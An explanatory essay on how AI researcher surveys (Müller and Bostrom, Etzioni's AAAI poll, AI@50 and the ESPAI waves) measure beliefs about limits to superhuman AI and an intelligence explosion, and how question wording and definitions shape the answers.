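# What AI researchers say about technical limits to superhuman AI, and how the wording of the question changes the answer

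## What kinds of limit are meant, and what a survey can measure

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. Since 2012, several research groups have asked AI researchers whether machines will reach that level, how soon, and whether the machines would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. Few surveys have asked directly whether a technical obstacle stands in the way, though journalists and officials often treat the answers as a verdict on that question. The answers can have different implications for it, depending on the kind of obstacle respondents had in mind and the wording they saw.

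Governments rely on expert opinion on this question. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which prominent researchers warned of catastrophe from AI, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General had proposed steps toward global governance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses this episode to show how readily officials defer to AI experts and how easily they mistake a divided field for a united one. The kind of limit matters for policy. If AI can never surpass people, preparing for superhuman AI is wasted effort. If only today's approach falls short, the preparation is early by an unknown amount. If superhuman AI arrives but improves slowly, governments have more time to watch and respond than if it improved rapidly.

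### Four claims

People who speak of "limits to AI" may be making any of four claims:

1. No method can produce superhuman AI. An obstacle of this sort is a blocking limit.
2. Current methods cannot produce it, though another approach might. This is a limit of current methods, which today mostly means training ever larger neural networks on more data with more computing power ("compute").
3. Superhuman AI is possible but far off.
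4. Superhuman AI is possible but will not set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes many times faster within a few years.

The idea of such a loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

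A hypothetical respondent shows how much one person's answers can differ between questions. She gives a 75% chance that current methods will fail to produce superhuman AI, a 10% chance that every method will fail, and a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion. The 10% is part of the 75%, because current methods fail if every method does. That leaves a 65% chance that current methods fail but another approach works, and a 25% chance that current methods work. She also gives a 40% chance that superhuman AI arrives before 2060, a 50% chance that it arrives later, and the same 10% chance that it never does. The intelligence explosion accounts for a third of the 90% chance that superhuman AI arrives.

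Her views are consistent, but she would count as a doubter in a survey only about current methods and as a believer in one only about whether superhuman AI is possible. A reader who knew only her 75% could conclude only that her probability of a blocking limit is at most 75%.

### The obstacles researchers propose

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the problem is architecture. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he says that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which pass an input through a fixed series of steps and never loop back. A program with a loop can follow a chain of connected stones on a Go board however long it is, but a feedforward circuit needs separate machinery for different lengths and shapes. The circuit therefore has to be enormous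 to capture the concept even roughly, and Russell calls the result "a glorified lookup table". Filling in the table takes vast amounts of data and still leaves gaps. His evidence is that ordinary human players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

Russell's argument is about one family of designs, so even if it is entirely right, it shows a limit of current methods. The same article mentions experts who see more promise in probabilistic programming, which expresses a model of the world as a program that handles uncertainty. The argument may also be weaker now, because a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in, which runs the circuit many times and acts as a kind of loop. The Go example still shows that a system can have large gaps despite very high average performance. The article also reports a survey finding about one approach, scaling up language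 models, which 76% of researchers thought was unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual work.

A second possible limit is the supply of training data. Language models learn from text that people have written, and Live Science cites projections that this text will run out around the end of the decade. Developers could then turn to private data or to text generated by other models, though training on generated text risks compounding errors and degrading the model. A method that could learn from less data, as children do, would avoid the problem.

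Compute and energy are another kind of limit. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is fading. Denser circuits draw more power and overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Physics comes closest of these limits to a blocking limit, because no change of method gets around it. But Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits on computation that progress could transform the world before those limits mattered.

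Hutter also assumes that a computer could in principle calculate everything in nature, including the human mind. On that assumption, the brain is proof that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Anyone who believes in a blocking limit must therefore reject the assumption, or hold that intelligence cannot rise far above the human level, or that no feasible search will ever find the designs that go further. These positions are respectable, but they are very different from worries about running out of training text.

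The last candidate is falling returns to research effort. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won over forty approvals from the US regulator per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding large amounts of labour and capital. Falling returns make progress slower and more expensive but don't rule out any particular level of it, so they mainly affect when superhuman AI might arrive and whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

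### Thorstad's case against an explosion, and the reply

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than that AI will speed up AI research. The singularity hypothesis, as he formulates it, says that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, and will keep growing until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and a fundamental break in history follows. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, so a reader can accept his whole argument and still expect superhuman AI.

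Thorstad starts with how much growth the hypothesis requires. A thousandfold rise in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubles every two. Most defenders assume faster, hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such a claim starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence. Hyperbolic curves have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

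He then gives his reasons to expect a slowdown. Even a mild decline in research productivity compounds into a severe one over many rounds of self-improvement. Bottlenecks also limit the overall gain. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight, and the laws of physics rule out some routes to improvement altogether.

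Thorstad adds that performance grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in compute have produced roughly linear gains. The transistor count of the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This seems the weakest part of his case, because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but there is no agreed measure, which is a problem for both sides.

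These points put the burden of proof on the defenders, and Thorstad finds that two leading ones do not meet it. David Chalmers holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person would have designed, which is a single case from the very start of computing, when good ideas were easiest to find. Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by the difficulty, and gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort, but the semiconductor figures show that the effort was not constant.

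The strongest reply accepts that ideas get harder to find and points out that the supply of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the mathematics, starting from a standard economic model of research:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI systems (how much research work they do per unit of compute), $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement, $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and $\beta$ captures the emptying pond. With a fixed human workforce, growth is slower than exponential. Once AI does the research, however, labour is the stock of compute $C$ times efficiency, so $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

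$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, growth is hyperbolic even with no new chips. Suppose no research effort is lost to duplication and each doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as much research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the research workforce, so the next one takes only three-quarters as long. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, each would take one and a half times as long, and growth would slow toward zero. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders build falling productivity into their models, but he doesn't estimate whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ for AI research.

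Nobody else has a firm estimate of $\lambda/\beta$, which economists call the returns to research, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as hard to estimate for frontier AI. The model can also be criticised for what it omits. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research labour and compute as separate inputs, and self-improvement peters out if a thousand times more researchers must wait for the same machines to run their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind OpenAI's early language models. Ord himself calls the result a labour explosion, since $A$ measures efficiency and not intelligence. He adds that a curve can head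 for infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks toward zero, and he expects something to stop the real process before then.

Other defenders argue for a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad considers such moves backpedalling, a complaint he discusses in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He has a point about the strong version, whose defenders have yet to provide evidence that growth would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. But a burst of progress that levels off after a few years would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense that survey teams ask about, and his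 argument does much less to rule that out.

### What a survey probability records

A researcher who gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance is reporting a degree of belief. The figure is not based on a record of past explosions, and a single outcome will not show whether it was right. Forecasters can test their probabilities only over many questions with known answers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AGI forecasting lacks such questions. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

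Survey teams usually publish the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. A few extreme replies have little effect on it, but it can hide a split. If four researchers say 2%, one says 20% and four say 90%, the median is 20%, a view that only one of them holds. Nine researchers who all said 20% would produce the same median. The mean, or average, would differ between the two groups (43% against 20%), although nobody in the divided group gave an answer near 43%. One survey's median for explosive growth within two years of human-level machines was 20%, and that figure alone cannot show whether the researchers agreed or were divided. A split would not be surprising, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

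Answers also change with a question's wording or format even when its meaning stays the same, which is called a framing effect. A survey can ask how likely a milestone is within 20 years (the fixed-years format) or in how many years it will become 50% likely (fixed-probabilities). Respondents' answers to the two formats don't match, as they would if their beliefs were settled. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years within a single definition of the milestone.

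The definitions of the milestones also matter. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The two sound almost the same, but researchers' median dates for them are decades apart. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom uses the name HLMI for a less demanding milestone, so comparing HLMI results across surveys requires checking the definitions. Some questions also tell respondents to assume that the milestone will be reached, so the answers can't show whether respondents think a limit will prevent it.

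Even a perfectly worded survey would not show what kind of knowledge the respondents draw on. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on philosophical and historical assumptions about whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technologies develop over the long run. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited researchers in the field, who attributes his fear of AI partly to being "mildly depressed". They also accept that questions about resources, plateaus and scaling are highly technical, and that outsiders have reason to defer to experts on them. A machine-learning researcher's opinion is therefore much more informative about whether current methods will stall than about whether every possible method must stall.

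## Two early polls that allowed the answer "never"

A survey that asks when AI will reach some level can also show who believes in a limit, if respondents may answer "never". Two early polls of AI researchers allowed that answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at the University of Oxford, ran the first in 2012 and 2013, and about 4% of respondents gave machines less than an even chance of ever matching typical workers. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, ran the second in 2016, and 25% of respondents said that superintelligence would never come. The polls asked about different machines and counted "never" in different ways, so the gap between these figures doesn't necessarily show a sharp disagreement about a blocking limit.

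### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a short online questionnaire sent to four groups. PT-AI was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many distrusted large claims about progress. AGI was the 111 people at two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford in December 2012. They were mostly technical people who wanted the field to return to general intelligence as its goal. EETN was the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers, who received the request through a mailing list. TOP100 was the hundred most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

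| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Median chance that machines greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The pooled results lean toward the AGI conferences, whose attendees supplied 42% of the replies. The overall median of 2040 is exactly theirs, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The most cited authors supplied only 17%. (A few people belonged to more than one group, and their replies count once in each.)

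The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom chose a new term and a test of behaviour because they expected phrases such as "human-level intelligence" or "singularity" to put some researchers off. They later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations that exist or the occupations in which most people work. Either way, the definition falls well short of superhuman AI, because a machine could meet it while the best people in every profession remained better.

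### What "never" meant at each level

For the timing question, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. For each level they could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% level, seven (4.1%) at 50% and 28 (16.5%) at 90%.

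The three figures measure different degrees of doubt. Someone who ticks "never" at 90% thinks the probability of HLMI will not reach 90% however long research goes on, but she might put it at 85% and still expect HLMI. Someone who ticks it at 50% thinks HLMI will more likely than not never appear, and someone who ticks it at 10% considers HLMI close to impossible. The ticks overlap, because anyone who says the probability will never reach 10% must say the same of 50% and 90%. The share of experts who thought HLMI would probably never exist was 4.1%, and the 16.5% who ticked "never" at 90% may include people who expected it.

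The replies without a tick are more informative. If everyone completed the question, 142 of the 170 replies, or about five in six, gave a year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. That leaves at most a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives, whether because of a technical barrier or for some other reason. These replies therefore imply that a technical limit is unlikely to stop AI at or below the level of a typical worker, but they don't show whether the respondents expected a limit above that level.

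Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly matters at 10% or 50%, but at 90% it makes the published median too early, because that median includes only answers that gave a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would probably move it past 2075.

### The people who did not reply

When 69% of recipients don't respond to a poll, it can easily miss the people most likely to answer "never". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the 1972 critique *What Computers Can't Do*, was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference but refused to take part in the poll. "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time," he told the organisers. Müller and Bostrom had foreseen this problem, and their invitation to the most cited authors asked them to reply even, or especially, if they thought the exercise misguided.

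Müller and Bostrom also tried to measure the bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one from PT-AI expected it between that group's mean and median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The check is also weak because a person who gives in to a second request probably objects to the questionnaire less than Dreyfus did, so the firmest doubters would be missing from the follow-up too.

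### Why the other 25% is not the chance of a limit

For the next question, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass the performance of every human in most professions within two years after that, and within 30. (The online form had "any human" where the published paper has "every human".) The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30. The ESPAI surveys have repeated this question since 2016.

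The remaining 25% covers every way in which machines could fail to greatly surpass people within 30 years, so it can't be read as the chance that a technical limit blocks superhuman AI. Machines might greatly surpass people in year 31 or year 200, or they might surpass people only modestly. The 25% could also include the chance that governments forbid the work or a war stops it, because the instruction to assume undisrupted science applied only to the timing question.

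The remainder also leaves out any limit that prevents HLMI itself, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Two imaginary respondents could both enter 75% on the form and still disagree widely about the chance of a blocking limit. The first is certain that HLMI will come. She gives a 75% chance that machines will greatly surpass people within 30 years of it and a 25% chance that they will do so later, so her chance of a blocking limit is zero. The second gives a 40% chance that no method can produce even HLMI, and otherwise expects it to arrive. If it does, he gives a 75% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years and a 25% chance that a technical barrier stops them for good. His chance of a blocking limit is 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%.

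Respondents didn't agree much on 75% either. The mean was 62%, and the standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, was 35 percentage points. Answers scattered evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many respondents must have answered near 0% or 100%. Some of the spread came from differences between groups. The median was 90% among attendees of the AGI conferences and 50% among the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom report in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This summarizes the first group's view fairly but the second's poorly, because the second group thought it as likely as not.

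A median of 50% among the most cited authors doesn't show that they believed in a limit. Someone who expects machines to take about 30 years to go from matching a typical worker to being vastly superhuman would answer 50% without believing in one.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on the wrong experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title that it gives for significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises the article in MIT Technology Review in which he published the results that September. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field",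 and the definition counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. It then asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- never: 25% (20 people)

That 25% is the share of fellows who ticked "never", not the average probability they gave it. If each fellow ticked the answer that seemed most likely, those who ticked "never" might have given it any probability from just over 25%, with the rest spread across the three time bands, up to 100%. Those who ticked another answer might have given "never" anything from zero to just under 50%. The average probability of "never" across all eighty fellows could then be anywhere between about 6% and about 62%. Müller and Bostrom's format, though complicated, does show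 how strong each person's doubt was.

It is also unclear why the twenty fellows ticked "never". Etzioni's question did not ask them to assume that research would continue, so a fellow could have ticked it because she believed humanity would destroy itself first or choose not to build such a machine. She could also have ticked it because of the definition. If she believed that no machine would ever surpass the best humans in general wisdom or social skills, she would have had to answer "never", even if she expected superhuman AI in the broader sense, with machines outperforming everyone at mathematics, engineering, medicine and nearly all other intellectual work.

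### Two headlines from the same eighty replies

In an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that view, the fellows who answered "more than 25 years" belong with those who answered "never", and together they make up 92.5% of the replies.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was annoyed to find his answer counted as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Dafoe suggested that the same data would have supported a very different headline, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

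Both readings use the same definition and the same eighty replies, but they group the 54 fellows in the middle differently. Etzioni put them with the twenty who said "never", because neither group expected superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell put them with the six who expected it within 25 years, because all sixty thought it would come. Their grouping is clearly the right one for judging whether a limit exists, since a person who expects superintelligence after 2041 does not think anything rules it out. But "inevitable" overstates what these fellows said, because someone who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving, most likely after 2041, would tick the same box as someone who is certain it will arrive.

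Dafoe and Russell's main complaint was that the survey could not support Etzioni's headline, however the answers were grouped, because it had no question about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and more than half of the respondents in their TOP100 group gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also argued that a danger still matters when it is far off, since by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Bostrom thought that the medians in his surveys put too little weight on late dates, and his case for worrying about superintelligence did not depend on its being near.

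They also argued that Etzioni's results agreed entirely with the ones he set out to refute. This is convincing on timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of HLMI, so most experts could be expected to place superintelligence, a much harder target, later still. Dafoe and Russell did not compare the "never" answers, where the two polls look furthest apart, but these can be reconciled too. A fellow who was sure that machines will match typical workers, but doubted that they will ever far exceed the best human minds in practically every field, would give a year in Müller and Bostrom's poll and answer "never" in Etzioni's.

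Dafoe and Russell told a cautionary tale about predicting "never". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to treat an eminent scientist's "never" as conclusive. It doesn't show how often such predictions fail, because people retell the predictions that failed and forget the many schemes that experts rightly dismissed.

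Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that claims about the risks of AI should rest on data. He said he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details, which he left to be settled over time.

### How far wording can move "never"

An older set of votes shows how wording affected the answers of a single audience. In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave the field its name. The audience included all the surviving participants of that meeting, several prominent researchers, some theorists and a group of graduate students. They answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. Müller took part, and he and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers.

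In one question, the organisers asked for the earliest date when machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". On the same day, the organisers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 14% of 110 voters chose "never". On a similar question about the brain's basic operations, the mental steps of thinking, 21% of 89 voters chose "never".

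Fifty people said "never" to the first question and fifteen to the second. Unless the two questions drew very different voters, a good number of people must have expected scientists to understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, but believed that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence. The likely reason is the word "every". Voters could choose "never" if they thought machines would always lack even one human faculty, perhaps humour or moral judgement. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires performance in most professions, so a missing faculty matters only if the work depends on it. The difference between 41% and their 4.1% therefore doesn't show that scepticism suddenly fell between 2006 and 2013. Some of the difference must also come from the different mix of people polled.

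In the early 1970s, Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level. A quarter of them chose the longest period on his published chart, more than 50 years. The chart has no entry for "never", so nobody can now tell whether they thought it would eventually happen or never would.

### Has anyone asked about a limit directly?

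None of these polls asked for the probability that a fundamental technical limit prevents superhuman AI. No known survey of AI researchers has asked for it, though one may exist.

The closest either poll came to measuring belief in a limit was an option in Müller and Bostrom's first question, which asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let respondents tick as many as they liked. About thirty people, or 17.8%, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer implies a limit that stops AI at a fairly low level of capability, because HLMI can't be built if no method helps to build it. But only seven replies gave HLMI less than an even chance of ever existing. Unless they skipped the timing question, at least 23 of the thirty or so who rejected every method also named a year by which HLMI would probably exist. Some may have meant that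 HLMI would emerge as a by-product of other work, and others may have been irritated by the list. Müller and Bostrom put the question first mainly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they guessed a date, and they gave little weight to the particular options. They also found no relevant correlation between these answers and the predicted dates, which would be very strange if the people who ticked that option were the ones who believed in a limit. The 17.8% is too inconsistent with the other answers to serve as an estimate of that belief.

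Recent polls still count how many people give each answer and do not ask for probabilities. In October 2026, for example, 3.9% of 103 researchers told the news site Cybernews that AGI cannot be achieved, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

A survey could ask directly how likely it is that superhuman AI will never exist. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, already asks this about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning an inner life of their own. Respondents enter a percentage from 0 to 100, rate their confidence in their estimates, and explain in their own words why they think such a system will or will not exist. The same three steps would work for superhuman AI. The percentage would record a 10% doubt, which is lost when respondents can only choose between a date and "never", and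 the written explanation would help separate people who expect a technical barrier from people who expect a ban or a catastrophe.

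## Three questions about an intelligence explosion, asked since 2016

In 2016, AI Impacts asked three questions about an intelligence explosion in its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), including a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about vastly better machines. It repeated all three in 2022 and 2023. The typical respondent thought the argument for an explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong, and gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become something like ten times faster within two years of HLMI.

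Because ESPAI's HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, it already counts as superhuman AI. The answers are therefore evidence about what superhuman AI would lead to, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone can build it.

### Who takes part

ESPAI surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two waves covered two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR.

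| Wave | Invited researchers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at all six venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at all six venues | 1,580 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 wave. They had 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15% of them. In a small pilot, people offered $50 had replied at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. They also kept the invitation vague about the survey's subject so that people's opinions about AI would not affect whether they took part. The 2023 wave covered a wider range of venues, which could have made its answers hard to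 compare with earlier ones, but where they checked, respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

AI Impacts published the 2024 wave only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. (The summary in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a slip, since the 2023 wave had 1,198 more respondents.)

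AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers see new systems first and use them most in their own work. Having too few of them in the sample may pull the answers toward slower progress. Portfolio mentions a separate panel on which the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did. But those heads have commercial reasons to sound confident, and their staff may not share their view.

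### What the questions ask

For the argument question, respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents then choose one of five bands for how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct", from "quite unlikely (0–20%)" to "quite likely (81–100%)".

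The other two questions ask for percentages, and *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* gives their wording. For the speed-up question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", within two years and within thirty years of that point.

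The vastly-better question is how likely machines are, under the same assumption, to become vastly better than humans at all professions. "Vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that did every job only slightly better than people, at a thousandth of the cost, would count. A respondent could therefore give a high answer because she expects computing to get cheap, even if she doubts that intelligence can rise far above the human level.

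The table gives the median answer for each wave, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
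| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

A sentence in the paper by Grace and colleagues gives the longer period in the vastly-better question as 20 years, but their table gives it as 30 years for every wave. Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave has no figures for any of the three questions, so the comparison stops at 2023.

AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so the number who answered the argument question is smaller than the total sample that reports about ESPAI usually lead with. In 2023, only 299 of the 2,778 respondents answered it, fewer than the 386 who did in 2022, when the whole sample was about a quarter of the size.

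The medians hardly moved in seven years. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that she kept the second wave as similar to the first as practical, so changes of wording are unlikely to have hidden a trend. But researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They apparently saw the new systems as evidence about when HLMI would arrive, but not about what would happen next. That is reasonable if their beliefs about an explosion rest on general views about research and economics, since a better chatbot does little to test those views. Opinion may also have shifted a little without changing the medians. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 20% while a fair number of respondents move from 10% to 15%.

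### A median on the edge of its band

Researchers' answers to the argument question are much more spread out than the median of "41–60%" suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the full answers for the first wave, and *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* reports them for the third.

| The argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
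| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In 2023, only about a quarter of respondents chose "about even", the band that contains the median. Nearly as many chose the lowest band, and 47% called the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, while 29% called it likely or quite likely. In 2016, the share of answers in the bottom two bands rounded to half, which puts the median on the border between "about even" and "unlikely". If around ten of the 299 respondents in 2023 had chosen "unlikely" instead of "about even", the published median would have been "21–40%", and the headline would have been that most researchers doubt an explosion.

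Grace and colleagues note that since 2016 a majority has rated the explosion as at least about an even chance. The 2023 majority was 53%, and a random sample of 299 has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the share among all the researchers they invited could easily be below half. A mean is less sensitive to where the bands begin and end, and placing everyone at the middle of their chosen band gives a mean of about 43% for 2016 and 44% for 2023. The small shifts between bands could also easily be due to chance.

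It is less clear what these people were agreeing or disagreeing with. The argument is that the feedback loop *could* make progress more than ten times faster, but only *if* AI does nearly all research and development. Someone might think the argument is "quite likely" to be correct and still expect no explosion, because she thinks governments would prevent one or AI will never do nearly all the research. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as the chance that progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI, which is a stronger claim than the one respondents read.

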